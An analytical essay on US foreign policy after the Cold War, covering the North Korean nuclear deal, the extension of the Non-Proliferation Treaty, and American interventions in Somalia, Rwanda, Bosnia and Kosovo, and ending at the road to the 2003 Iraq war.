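North Korea had a stronger bargaining position than Gorbachev did after he let a united Germany join NATO. It kept its plants and fuel rods, so it could restart its nuclear program if the Americans stopped delivering what they had promised, and the United States could stop oil shipments if North Korea broke the freeze. These threats made the early steps fairly credible, and the freeze lasted eight years under continuous inspection.

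The deal's later steps depended on political support that neither government could count on. Clinton promised to use "the full powers" of his office to get the reactors built (*US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances*, 1994). If the project failed through no fault of North Korea's, he would seek to provide one from the United States, subject to the approval of Congress. Less than three weeks later, Republicans won both houses. Many of them considered the deal appeasement, and getting money for the oil was a struggle every year. Defense Secretary William Perry used emergency defense funds for some of the first deliveries. He later said that Congress left no chance of moving toward a peace agreement or diplomatic relations, so the State Department gave up trying. By late 2002, the Congressional Research Service (2002) did not expect the reactors until well after 2010.

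North Korea also fell short of its commitments. IAEA officials complained in 1997 that it had still not fully accepted their safeguards. In 1998 it fired a missile over Japan. The Agreed Framework did not forbid this, but the launch made Japanese voters less willing to pay for North Korea's reactors. By the end of the decade, American intelligence agencies were seeing signs that North Korea was buying equipment from Pakistan to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. The Agreed Framework did not mention enrichment, but it required steps to carry out a 1992 agreement between the two Koreas that banned it.

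### From enrichment to the first test

In October 2002 James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state, went to Pyongyang and demanded that North Korea dismantle the uranium program before any further talks. North Korean officials first denied having one, then seemed to admit it. In November KEDO's members stopped the oil shipments. In December North Korea announced that it would restart Yongbyon, and it cut the IAEA's seals. On January 10, 2003, it declared that it was leaving the NPT. By the end of June, Froscher writes, it had extracted the plutonium from the 1994 rods. It tested its first nuclear device on October 9, 2006.

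The simplest explanation for the deal's collapse is that North Korea always meant to cheat. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 1994 that he expected it to, and the enrichment effort seems to have begun before George W. Bush took office. But the same conviction also misled the agency. In 1998 it identified an underground site at Kumchang-ri as a secret copy of the Yongbyon nuclear complex. North Korea let Americans visit in return for 400,000 tons of food aid, and they found the site unsuitable for a reactor.

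North Korean officials blamed the United States for the late reactors and the missing diplomatic benefits. Perry accepts much of the complaint but thinks North Korea still had "a pretty good deal" and could have stayed in it. Froscher blames the general hostility between the two sides, which a technical freeze did little to reduce. These accounts are compatible if North Korea kept the visible part of the bargain while preparing for its failure. That would explain why it maintained the plutonium freeze for eight years while it sought centrifuges.

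Washington's decision to stop the oil is harder to defend. Perry said it set off the new crisis, although he acknowledged that the uranium program had provoked it. Ashton Carter told the Senate in February 2003 that enrichment would take years to yield as much bomb material as the fuel rods already contained. The cutoff gave North Korea an excuse to use those rods within months. Bush's advisers had reason to fear that ignoring the violation would reward it, but they had no plan for keeping the plutonium frozen once the oil stopped.

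### Did the deal buy useful time?

Ashton Carter estimated that without the freeze North Korea could have had about fifty bombs' worth of plutonium by 2003. In 1994 the Heritage Foundation's *North Korea's Nuclear Threat Challenges the World and Tests America's Resolve* forecast that the 50-megawatt reactor at Yongbyon could produce material for six bombs a year, perhaps from 1995. Seven years of production would have come to 42, and the rods held about six more, which brings the total close to Carter's figure. But North Korea's economy collapsed in the mid-1990s and hundreds of thousands of people starved, so it might not have finished the reactor on schedule, and fifty is better read as an upper estimate.

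The freeze had some permanent effects. The two unfinished reactors decayed while work was suspended, and North Korea never completed either. It later built up its arsenal with the small reactor and enriched uranium, and in 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a working enrichment plant. Further agreements in 2005 and 2007 slowed the program without ending it. By September 2017 North Korea had carried out six nuclear tests. In 2025 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that it had around 50 warheads and enough material for up to 40 more.

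The deal was worth making, even though it failed. For a few billion dollars, most of it other countries' money, the United States avoided a war that its planners feared and kept North Korea from producing plutonium for eight years. But it used the time badly. Carter recalled that after 1994 Washington turned to Bosnia and Haiti and had no wider strategy for North Korea until Perry reviewed the policy in 1998 and 1999. The review led to talks that, in Perry's view, came close to an agreement on missiles and nuclear weapons in late 2000, though the two sides had not settled how to verify it. Clinton's term ended before they reached an agreement, and Bush did not take up the talks where Clinton had left off.

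By February 2003 the strike plan had also lost much of its value. News reports described trucks carrying the fuel rods away from Yongbyon, and Carter warned that neither inspectors nor bombs would be able to reach them.

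## Were the rules against nuclear weapons enforced equally?

North Korea is the only country that has announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the time it left in 2003, almost every other government had accepted the treaty permanently, in a May 1995 decision that the Clinton administration had worked hard to get.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and divides its members into two classes. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and lets IAEA inspectors check its civilian nuclear material. In return, it gets a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise, in Article VI, of negotiations "in good faith" on nuclear disarmament. Inspectors can check the ban on acquiring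 weapons by measuring whether plutonium is missing, but the promise to negotiate is too imprecise for anyone to prove that a government has broken it.

Italy and West Germany were among the countries that refused to accept such terms forever, so the drafters set a time limit. After 25 years, a majority of members would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The members could have extended it by a single day, according to an oral history from ADST, an archive of American diplomats' recollections.

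### Permanence without a vote

The United States, its allies and Russia wanted to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) permanently. A week before the conference opened in New York, *The NPT Extension Conference* (1995), from the CIA's Office of Scientific and Weapons Research, counted about 92 governments in favor. That was two more than the 90 needed for a majority of the 178 members, and the paper warned that success was "by no means assured". A narrow win would also have been risky, because any government that lost the vote could leave the treaty on three months' notice.

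Thomas Graham, who led the American campaign to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, toured dozens of capitals. Venezuela's chief delegate resigned when his government switched to the American position. Indonesia and several other non-aligned countries proposed renewable 25-year terms instead, but by early May 1995 Canada had recruited more than a hundred sponsors for indefinite extension.

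The United States also made concessions. It dropped its demand that countries be able to leave the nuclear test ban, then under negotiation, easily after ten years, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. The five nuclear-weapon states also gave assurances about not using nuclear weapons against countries that had none. The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, combined the extension with stronger reviews every five years and a set of principles, an idea from South Africa. The principles called for a complete test ban by 1996 and "systematic and progressive efforts" to cut nuclear arsenals.

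Arab governments objected to extending the treaty indefinitely while Israel had nuclear weapons and remained outside it. The United States, Britain and Russia therefore sponsored a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, though its text did not name Israel. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995* concludes that members could not have extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote unless this issue was addressed. On May 11, they adopted the whole package, including the extension and the resolution, without a vote. The Acronym Institute's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995) calls the package "politically binding", meaning that no court could enforce its promises.

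The Acronym Institute estimates that as many as a third of the members might have refused to go along without the accompanying decisions. That would still have left about 119 countries, well above the 90 needed to win. So the United States could probably have made the treaty permanent without the concessions. It made them to get the consent of governments it could have outvoted, which is good evidence for Ikenberry's view of why a leader restrains itself.

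### What leverage did the others give up?

When the countries without nuclear weapons agreed in 1995 to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, they gave up the chance to refuse renewal later. Like Gorbachev in 1990, they could not take their concession back. Selezneva (2025), in *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension*, argues that they would certainly have been less willing to extend the treaty without the prospect of a test ban. Governments signed the ban in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never taken effect. The 1995 conference also called for a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, which still does not exist.

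Their leverage was weaker than it looks, though. If the treaty had lapsed, Indonesia or Egypt would have had more to fear from newly armed neighbors than the United States would, so a threat to let it lapse would not have been very credible. Renewable terms would have given them a regular occasion to bargain, but they would have had to persuade Washington that they were willing to lose the treaty.

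### The warheads outside Russia

When the Soviet Union dissolved, more than 3,000 of its long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Ukraine alone had about 1,900, more than Britain, France and China combined. But Moscow controlled the launch codes, and Ukraine could not maintain the warheads for long without Russian help. In the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, all three countries agreed to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons.

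Belarus and Kazakhstan did so fairly quickly. Ukraine's parliament held out for money and protection. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send its warheads to Russia in return for reactor fuel, debt relief and American aid. It joined the treaty on December 5, 1994, the day it signed the Budapest Memorandum with the United States, Britain and Russia. By the end of 1996 the last warheads had left all three countries.

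In the memorandum, the three powers promised to respect Ukraine's existing borders, to refrain from force and economic coercion against it, and not to use nuclear weapons against it. If Ukraine suffered aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used", they would seek immediate help from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. They also agreed to consult if questions arose about these commitments. American officials insisted on the word "assurances" in the English text because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to fight.

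Belarus received the same promises. Its delegate told the 1995 conference that indefinite extension was the basis for "speedy progress" toward eliminating nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations record (1995). In 2013, when Belarus complained that American sanctions amounted to economic coercion, the US embassy in Minsk replied that the memorandum was not legally binding.

Russia broke the Budapest Memorandum far more seriously by seizing Crimea in 2014 and invading the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Ukraine asked for the promised consultations in March 2014, but the Russian foreign minister would not attend. Putin suggested that the revolution in Kyiv had created a new state to which Russia had promised nothing. The United States and Britain later sent Ukraine large quantities of weapons, but the memorandum did not require them to.

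In 1993 the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent, because it could not match Russia's army and nobody else would defend it. He was right about the danger and largely right about the lack of defenders. But Ukraine may not have been able to keep the weapons. Its economy was collapsing, it had no working control over the warheads, and both Washington and Moscow were determined to remove them. Trying to keep them would have meant defying both governments and being exposed to a Russian attack during the year or more Ukraine needed to gain control. Still, the invasions showed other governments that a written assurance is worth little without a penalty for breaking it. Clinton said in 2023 that he felt terrible about having persuaded Ukraine to disarm.

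### India and Pakistan after 1998

India tested nuclear weapons on May 11 and 13, 1998, and Pakistan followed on May 28 and 30. Neither had joined the treaty, so neither had broken it, but both were subject to an American law, the Glenn Amendment. It requires cuts in aid and trade when any country outside the official five tests a nuclear weapon, and the president cannot simply decline to impose them (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). Clinton ended most aid and all arms sales, stopped government credits and opposed World Bank loans. The Security Council condemned the tests in Resolution 1172 on June 6 and urged both countries to halt their weapons programs and join the treaty, but it imposed no penalties.

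The automatic sanctions began to weaken within weeks. In July Congress exempted farm credits, in time for American growers to bid on a large Pakistani wheat purchase. In October it let the president suspend other penalties for a year, and Clinton used that power in November. George W. Bush lifted the remaining nuclear sanctions on both countries on September 22, 2001, when he needed Pakistan's help for a war in Afghanistan.

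Bush then went further for India. In July 2005 he and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced that the United States would seek to open nuclear trade with India. In return, India would continue its halt on testing and separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, and it later agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection. The deal also needed an exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries had formed in response to India's first nuclear test, in 1974. The group decides by consensus, and Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among those that resisted, but they gave way in September 2008 after heavy American lobbying.

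The deal's supporters argued that India had not sold its weapons technology to anyone, that more of its reactors would be open to inspectors, and that a stronger India would help offset China. The critics had the better argument about the treaty, because India gained the nuclear trade that other countries had received for giving up the bomb. India could also burn imported uranium in its civilian reactors and save its own for weapons. Pakistan asked for similar treatment. Washington did not grant it, but China sold Pakistan more reactors without seeking an exemption.

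### Israel's arrangement

Israel never needed a waiver. By most accounts it had nuclear weapons by the late 1960s. In September 1969 President Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, reached an unwritten understanding that Israel would neither test nor declare its weapons and the United States would stop pressing it to join the treaty. By staying silent about its weapons, Israel also avoided sanctions under the Glenn Amendment. In 1979 an American satellite detected a double flash over the South Atlantic that many analysts believed was an Israeli test, but a White House panel concluded that it probably wasn't a nuclear explosion.

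American governments had some reason to prefer this silence. If Israel had declared its weapons, Egypt or Iraq would have been under more pressure to build their own. But the silence also meant that Washington publicly supported a Middle East free of nuclear weapons while protecting the region's only arsenal.

### Miller's hidden successes

Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) that a government with much to lose from American sanctions will avoid starting a nuclear program if it expects to be punished. The governments that start anyway are mostly the ones that need the United States least, so sanctions imposed on them usually fail. Miller thinks cases such as India's make sanctions look less effective than they are, because such cases leave out the countries that never started.

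A made-up example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose 100 governments want the bomb, and 80 of them depend on the United States. The threat of sanctions deters 72 of the 80, so the other 8 start programs, along with the 20 that don't depend on the United States. If sanctions then stop 4 of those 28, the success rate among started programs is about 14 percent, although sanctions or the threat of them stopped 76 of the 100 governments.

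The success rate in Miller's own data is also about 14 percent. He listed episodes in which the United States imposed nonproliferation sanctions, and found that they succeeded in only 3 of 22 cases once a program had started, according to *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of his book *Stopping the Bomb*. That rate leaves out governments deterred from starting a program, which are hard to tell apart from those that never wanted nuclear weapons. To address this, Miller compared countries across the world from 1950 to 2000, measuring their dependence on the United States by trade, economic and military aid, and American troops on their soil. In the mid-1970s Congress passed laws that made sanctions much more likely. If the threat of sanctions deterred governments, dependence should have discouraged new programs more strongly after those laws than before,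 and he found that it did. The pattern held whether or not he took treaty membership into account.

The cases of South Korea and Taiwan also support the argument. Both began nuclear weapons programs before the new laws, apparently without expecting serious punishment, and gave them up under American pressure.

The reviewers mostly accepted that sanctions had worked, but doubted how much of the decline they explained. Matthew Fuhrmann noted that the treaty took effect in 1970, so it may have influenced even countries that had not joined. Julia Macdonald pointed to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which began restricting exports at almost the same time as the American laws. Andrew Coe argued that Moscow had been restraining its own allies. The number of cases is also small. Nearly a dozen programs began between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have begun since, according to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown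 University's profile of his research. Miller has good evidence that the threat deterred some governments, but there are too few programs to say precisely how many.

### Was it a double standard?

Miller found that the United States put heavy pressure on its own friends, which complicates the charge of favoritism. *The Reputation for Restraint* (Bélanger 2018) describes American leniency toward allies between the 1950s and the 1970s, followed by extensive efforts to keep both friends and foes from getting the bomb. The United States treated countries much less equally once they had it.

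| Country | Membership of the treaty | American treatment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea and Taiwan | Members | Threats to aid and security ties | Gave up their programs |
| Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan | Joined in 1993–94 | Pressure, money and assurances | Gave up inherited weapons |
| Israel | Never joined | No pressure to join after 1969 | Kept its weapons |
| India | Never joined | Sanctions in 1998, lifted by 2001; nuclear trade from 2008 | Kept its weapons |
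| Pakistan | Never joined | Aid cut in 1990; new sanctions in 1998, lifted by 2001 | Kept its weapons |

Pakistan's treatment followed American needs most closely. Washington overlooked its nuclear program while Soviet troops were in Afghanistan, cut off aid the year after they left, and lifted sanctions over its nuclear tests when the United States itself wanted to fight in Afghanistan. Kaplow (2015) argues that governments decide whether to punish a violator partly based on which security agreements it has joined, because these reveal its intentions. That argument can't explain why India, which had rejected both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the test ban, got the most generous terms. India's value to the United States against China is a better explanation.

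Such forgiveness weakens the threat that Miller describes. A government that expects to be useful to Washington can reasonably hope that sanctions will be short, provided it finishes its bomb first. The United States can also make the opposite mistake and keep punishing governments that comply. Miller (2019) later recommended making sanctions relief prompt and meaningful after a deal, since a government has little reason to stop its weapons program if it expects the penalties to stay. Bell and Tretter (2023) expect the United States to find such deals harder to make and uphold, and to have to offer more in return.

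### The conference of 2026

The Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference failed in spring 2026, as it had in 2015 and 2022. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which had been under international inspection. On May 22, after four weeks of talks, the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) adds that Russia, China and Iran blocked a procedural decision on improving future reviews.

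The United States had itself blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East zone, even though it had sponsored the zone twenty years earlier. Russia blocked agreement in 2022 over references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional disputes. But Arab governments had accepted the treaty's permanent extension partly because of a promise about their region, so they can hardly be expected to leave it off the agenda.

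Even if the conference had agreed on a text, it would have offered little on disarmament. Flatoff and Kimball write that the five nuclear-weapon states disagreed about much else but worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the deleted language included the principle that indefinite extension of the treaty does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons.

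Permanent extension took away the renewal vote that countries without nuclear weapons could have used to resist. Under Indonesia's 1995 plan, the first 25-year term would have ended in 2020, between two failed conferences. But permanent extension also meant that delegates could leave New York in 2026 without agreeing on anything and the treaty would remain in force.

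## How often did the United States use force, and when did it stay out?

In the 1990s, Washington threatened smaller states over their nuclear programs, but it also sent troops and aircraft abroad for many other reasons. Published counts of how often it has done so since the Cold War range from four to about a hundred because they measure different things.

### Counting wars

Monteiro counted only wars between states, using the Correlates of War, a standard academic list of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The list includes four wars fought by the United States between 1990 and 2011: Kuwait in 1991, Kosovo in 1999, Afghanistan from 2001 and Iraq from 2003. To compare periods, he added up "great-power years", counting one for each calendar year that each country was a great power. Two superpowers over 44 years therefore make 88.

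| | 1816–1945 (several great powers) | 1946–1989 (two) | 1990–2011 (one) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Years at war | 143 (18%) | 14 (16%) | 13 (59%) |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Such wars per great-power year | 4.2% | 3.4% | 18.2% |

The jump from 16 to 59 percent arises partly because the Cold War figure averages the United States with the Soviet Union, whose long war against Afghan insurgents doesn't count as a war between states. The 14 Cold War years of war are probably four in Korea, nine in Vietnam and one for the Soviet invasion of Hungary. If so, the United States alone was at war in 13 of the Cold War's 44 years, or 30 percent, and its rate doubled after 1989 instead of nearly quadrupling.

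Most of the 13 years the United States spent at war after 1989 came after 2000. It was at war in 1991, in 1999 and in every year from 2001 to 2011. From 1990 through 2000, it was at war in two years out of eleven, or 18 percent, the same share as the great powers before 1945.

Wohlforth (2012), in a review of Monteiro's article, called the measure "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". He estimated that the long counterinsurgency campaigns in those two countries accounted for well over 90 percent of the casualties and costs of American wars since 1990. He argued that by almost any other measure, such as the number of wars or a person's chance of dying in one, the period was the most peaceful since the seventeenth century. Great powers had not fought each other. This was a fair description of the first two decades, though he wrote it before the worst years in Syria and Russia's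 full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It doesn't contradict Monteiro's figures, because the world can become more peaceful while its strongest state fights more.

### Counting interventions

The widest count, in Sidita Kushi and Monica Toft's *Introducing the Military Intervention Project* (2023), lists almost 400 American interventions since 1776, more than a quarter of them after the Cold War. It includes fighting, threats, displays of force and confirmed covert operations, according to Responsible Statecraft's *post-9/11 era one of the most militarily aggressive in US history* (2022). A narrower dataset, *International Military Intervention, 1989-2005*, counts only cases in which regular forces move or fire into another country, so a threat alone would not qualify.

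Half of Kushi and Toft's 392 cases fall between 1950 and 2019. On those rounded figures, the United States intervened about two and a half times a year from 1950 to 1989 and a little over three times a year from 1990 to 2019. That is a rise of about a third, much smaller than the one in Monteiro's table. The interventions also became more violent. Since September 2001, by their coding, every case has involved the actual use of force or war. (This is hard to square with the carriers that Washington sent toward North Korea in 2017, which look like a display.)

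The totals depend heavily on what researchers include. The Center for Strategic Studies' *MIP Research* gives a preliminary list of more than 500 cases, over a third of them after 1999. Kushi thinks the final list still misses some secret operations.

Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft (2025), in *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention*, tested whether the increase was more than chance. After accounting for the tendency of one intervention to follow another, they still found a statistically significant rise after 1990. They added that unipolarity may make the leading state more warlike without making the international system as a whole more warlike.

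The Cold War ended only once, though, and much else changed around that time. Yugoslavia broke up, guided bombs made air campaigns less risky for the attacker, and al-Qaeda later attacked New York and Washington. No model can fully separate the effect of unipolarity from the effects of these changes. Wohlforth also pointed out that the United States turned from direct intervention to proxy wars after Korea and Vietnam, while the world was still bipolar, so its habits can change without a change in the distribution of power. He regarded the wars after 1991 as "permitted but not dictated by unipolarity". A better way to examine that claim is to compare cases in which the United States decided differently while its primacy stayed the same.

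### Somalia

During the Cold War, first the Soviet Union and then the United States armed Somalia's dictator, Mohamed Siad Barre, because they wanted to use his ports on the Horn of Africa. Rebels overthrew him in January 1991, when neither country needed him much anymore. Rival militias divided the country, and war and drought brought famine. In December 1992 the Security Council unanimously authorized force to protect food deliveries, and President George H. W. Bush sent about 25,000 troops.

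The relief effort went fairly well. In May 1993 the Americans handed over to a UN force. With Washington's support, that force took on the much larger task of disarming the militias and rebuilding a government. In June gunmen loyal to the warlord Mohamed Farah Aidid killed 24 Pakistani peacekeepers, and American special forces were soon hunting him. On October 3 they raided a building in Mogadishu to seize two of his lieutenants. Militiamen shot down two helicopters, and 18 American soldiers died in the battle, along with several hundred Somalis.

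Four days later Clinton announced that he would send reinforcements but bring all the troops home by March 31, 1994. Congress wrote the deadline into law by cutting off funding after that date. On October 11 a ship carrying military trainers to Haiti turned back because a hostile crowd on the dock was shouting about Somalia. Mogadishu raised the political risk of any mission that voters might think optional, but it did not end American intervention. Clinton sent 20,000 troops to Haiti a year later.

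### Rwanda

On April 6, 1994, less than two weeks after the last American combat troops left Somalia, someone shot down the plane carrying Rwanda's president. Hutu extremists then began murdering the Tutsi minority and moderate Hutu politicians. They killed some 800,000 people in a hundred days, according to *Bystanders to Genocide* (Power, 2001).

The UN had about 2,500 peacekeepers in Rwanda under a Canadian general, Roméo Dallaire. He had wanted 5,000, but his superiors warned him that the United States would never agree to pay for them. In January an informant had told him that the extremists planned to murder Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw. They killed ten on April 7, and Belgium withdrew. Power found that the United States then led a successful effort to remove most of the remaining peacekeepers, obstructed reinforcements and refused to jam the radio stations directing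 killers to their victims. American officials also avoided the word "genocide" because they feared that using it would oblige them to act.

On May 3 Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 25, which set conditions for supporting UN peacekeeping. Officials were to ask whether a mission served American interests, had clear objectives and had a foreseeable end. If American troops would take part, they also had to consider whether the risks were acceptable and whether Congress and the public would support it. The Security Council had already voted on April 21 to cut Dallaire's force to 270, so the directive can't have caused the withdrawal. But officials had been drafting it for more than a year and were already thinking in similar terms. The United States also owed the UN half a billion dollars, and Congress wanted fewer missions.

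How much American officials knew about the killing in Rwanda is still in dispute. Des Forges (2000), in *Shame; Rationalizing Western Apathy on Rwanda*, argues that within two days they knew extremists had seized control and the killing had spread beyond the capital. A CIA study three months earlier had included a forecast of half a million deaths. In a reply printed with her letter, the political scientist Alan Kuperman says that this was only one of the study's three scenarios, that Des Forges did not raise the prospect of genocide in her own newspaper article on April 17, and that Clinton could not have known of a nationwide genocide until about April 20. Des Forges has the stronger case on when Washington had reason to be alarmed, though Kuperman's date is when it could have been sure.

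Kuperman also disputes how many people an intervention could have saved. Perhaps 250,000 Tutsi were dead after little more than two weeks. He calculated that an American division and its equipment would weigh about 26,500 tons and the region's airfields could receive at most 800 tons a day, so the airlift alone would take 33 days. Troops would have begun protecting people before the airlift finished, but Kuperman concludes in *The Limits of Humanitarian Intervention* that they would have come too late for at least three-quarters of the Tutsi who died, whom he numbers at 500,000. Des Forges thought a smaller force already on the scene could have deterred the killers. She noted that angry telephone calls from foreign governments had twice stopped attacks on Tutsi sheltering in a Kigali hotel. Kuperman answered that Hutu forces in the capital outnumbered the European troops evacuating foreigners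 by five to one.

Kuperman's argument about logistics is persuasive, but it answers only part of Power's case. He asks what a large American expedition could have done once Clinton could be certain of the genocide. Her most serious charges concern the peacekeepers already in Rwanda, who could have stayed without any airlift. Even by his estimate, intervention could have saved up to 125,000 people, more than died in the whole Bosnian war.

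By late May the Security Council had authorized a new force. An American diplomat recalls in The Foreign Service Journal (2019) that officials at one Washington meeting discussed what color to paint its armored vehicles. The troops and equipment took another three months to arrive.

### Bosnia

War began in Bosnia in April 1992, after it declared independence from Yugoslavia. Bosnian Serb forces, armed by Belgrade, seized most of the country. American officials spent far more time on Bosnia than on Rwanda. Samantha Power, quoted in the Carnegie Council's *A Problem from Hell* (2002), attributed the difference to "politics, politics, politics".

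For three years, attention led to little action. In May 1993 Clinton's secretary of state, Warren Christopher, toured Europe to propose bombing the Serbs and lifting a UN arms embargo that mostly hurt the Bosnian government. Britain and France refused because they had peacekeepers on the ground whom the Serbs could attack or take hostage. Clinton would not send American troops, so he was in a poor position to overrule them. Russia also disliked the idea of bombing, but the allies' objection was enough to stop it.

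In July 1995 Bosnian Serb troops captured Srebrenica, which the UN had declared a safe area, and murdered about 8,000 men and boys. Congress voted to break the arms embargo, and Clinton vetoed the bill. He had promised to send American troops to cover the peacekeepers' retreat if the UN mission collapsed, so Americans might soon have to go to Bosnia even if he did nothing. NATO began bombing on August 30, while Croatian and Bosnian government forces advanced on the ground. The warring parties agreed to peace at Dayton, Ohio, in November. About 20,000 American troops and a Russian brigade joined the force that policed it.

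Kushi and Toft, citing earlier research, list Bosnia among a type of intervention that typically failed to meet its humanitarian and democratic aims. That seems too harsh, since the war stopped and has not resumed, though Bosnia's politics are still divided along ethnic lines. The delay in intervening is easier to criticize, because most of the war's victims were dead before NATO began its roughly three-week bombing campaign.

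### Kosovo

Kosovo was a Serbian province with an ethnic Albanian majority. In 1998 Serbian forces fighting separatist guerrillas there began driving Albanians out of their villages. Russia and China would have vetoed any Security Council resolution authorizing an attack on Yugoslavia, so NATO bombed the country without one for 78 days, starting on March 24, 1999. On March 26 the Council voted twelve to three against a Russian-backed demand that NATO stop.

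Clinton said on the first night of the air war that he did not intend to send ground troops to fight, and NATO pilots mostly stayed above 15,000 feet. Serbian air defenses shot down an F-117, a type of stealth aircraft that had come through the Gulf War undamaged, but NATO had no combat deaths. These limits did little to protect Kosovo's Albanians. Serbian forces expelled about 850,000 of them during the campaign, though most returned within weeks of its end. The House of Representatives split 213 to 213 in April on a resolution supporting the air war, but it also refused to order a withdrawal. Clinton continued the bombing, with funding from Congress.

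On May 7 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had picked the building, believing it was a Yugoslav military supply office. Clinton apologized and the United States later paid $32.5 million, but many Chinese never accepted that it was a mistake. Crowds attacked the American embassy in Beijing, and China suspended military contacts.

Russia's prime minister, Yevgeny Primakov, was flying to Washington when he learned that the bombing was about to begin, and he ordered his plane to turn around over the Atlantic. Russia froze its cooperation with NATO. But it needed Western loans, and in June it helped persuade the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, to withdraw from Kosovo. About 200 Russian soldiers then drove from Bosnia and occupied Kosovo's main airport before NATO troops arrived. Wesley Clark, the alliance's American commander,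 wanted to block the runway to keep out Russian reinforcements, but the British general at the scene refused to risk a clash.

The 2011 intervention in Libya showed the limits of the humanitarian case for force. NATO, which had a Security Council mandate to protect civilians, helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, and the country later fell into civil war.

### More intervention, or more discretion?

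| Decision | What permitted or encouraged action | What stopped or limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Somalia, 1992–94 | Security Council approval; a visible famine | American deaths; a deadline from Congress |
| Rwanda, 1994 | No rival power stood in the way | Little American interest; fear of another Somalia |
| Bosnia, 1992–95 | Srebrenica; the danger of a UN collapse | Allies with troops at risk; Clinton's refusal to send his own |
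| Kosovo, 1999 | Agreement within NATO; Russian weakness | Fear of casualties, which ruled out a ground war |

Within sixteen months, the United States intervened in Somalia and stayed out of Rwanda. It had no rival at either time, so unipolarity can't explain the difference. Unipolarity did give American presidents more choice, but that could mean fewer interventions as well as more. Rwanda fits Beckley's point, in the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, that a leader without a rival has less reason to care about remote places. Kushi and Toft note that a country that intervened only to protect its security should have intervened less after 1991.

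By their own count, however, the United States intervened somewhat more often after the Soviet collapse. Losing its rival removed a motive for intervening, but also a reason to hold back. Kosovo is the clearest example of the second effect. An American president would have thought much harder about bombing a European country for 78 days if a Soviet Union at full strength had objected. Washington remained cautious about Russia's own territory, and only criticized the two wars in Chechnya.

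Most of the remaining limits came from home and from allies. US leaders wanted UN or NATO approval partly for domestic reasons. Interviews with senior policymakers in *Why seek international organisation approval under unipolarity* indicate that avoiding soft balancing was not their main reason, and the article's subtitle points instead to "appeasing Congress".

These limits were strong only while the stakes looked small. Eighteen deaths led the United States to end its mission in Somalia, but it stayed in Afghanistan for twenty years and lost more than 2,400 troops there. In 1999, the House split evenly over bombing Serbia. Three days after al-Qaeda's attacks in September 2001, Congress authorized force against those responsible, with only one member voting no.

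## Why did the United States invade Iraq in 2003?

Al-Qaeda organized the September 2001 attacks from Afghanistan, where the Taliban government sheltered it. By the end of that year, American aircraft and Afghan militias had driven the Taliban from power. In March 2003, the United States invaded Iraq, which had no part in the attacks, to remove weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist.

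### From inspections to invasion

When the Gulf War ended in 1991, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and said economic sanctions would stay in place until it did. UN inspectors destroyed much of this arsenal, but Iraqi officials hid documents and lied to them. Iraq admitted the full extent of its biological program only in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen it, defected to Jordan.

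By 1998 Washington had largely given up on changing Saddam's behavior. The Iraq Liberation Act, which Congress passed that October, made his removal official American policy. The historian Joseph Stieb points out in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023), a review of the scholarship, that Congress passed no such act for Iran or North Korea. In December the weapons inspectors left ahead of four days of American and British bombing, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years.

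George W. Bush made no serious move against Saddam Hussein in his first nine months as president. In November 2001, after the September 11 attacks, he asked for a new Iraq war plan. His National Security Strategy of September 2002, which also restated the case for primacy, announced that the United States would act against emerging threats "before they are fully formed". The strategy called this preemption, which normally means striking first against an imminent attack, but it described preventive war, which is fought against a threat that is not yet imminent.

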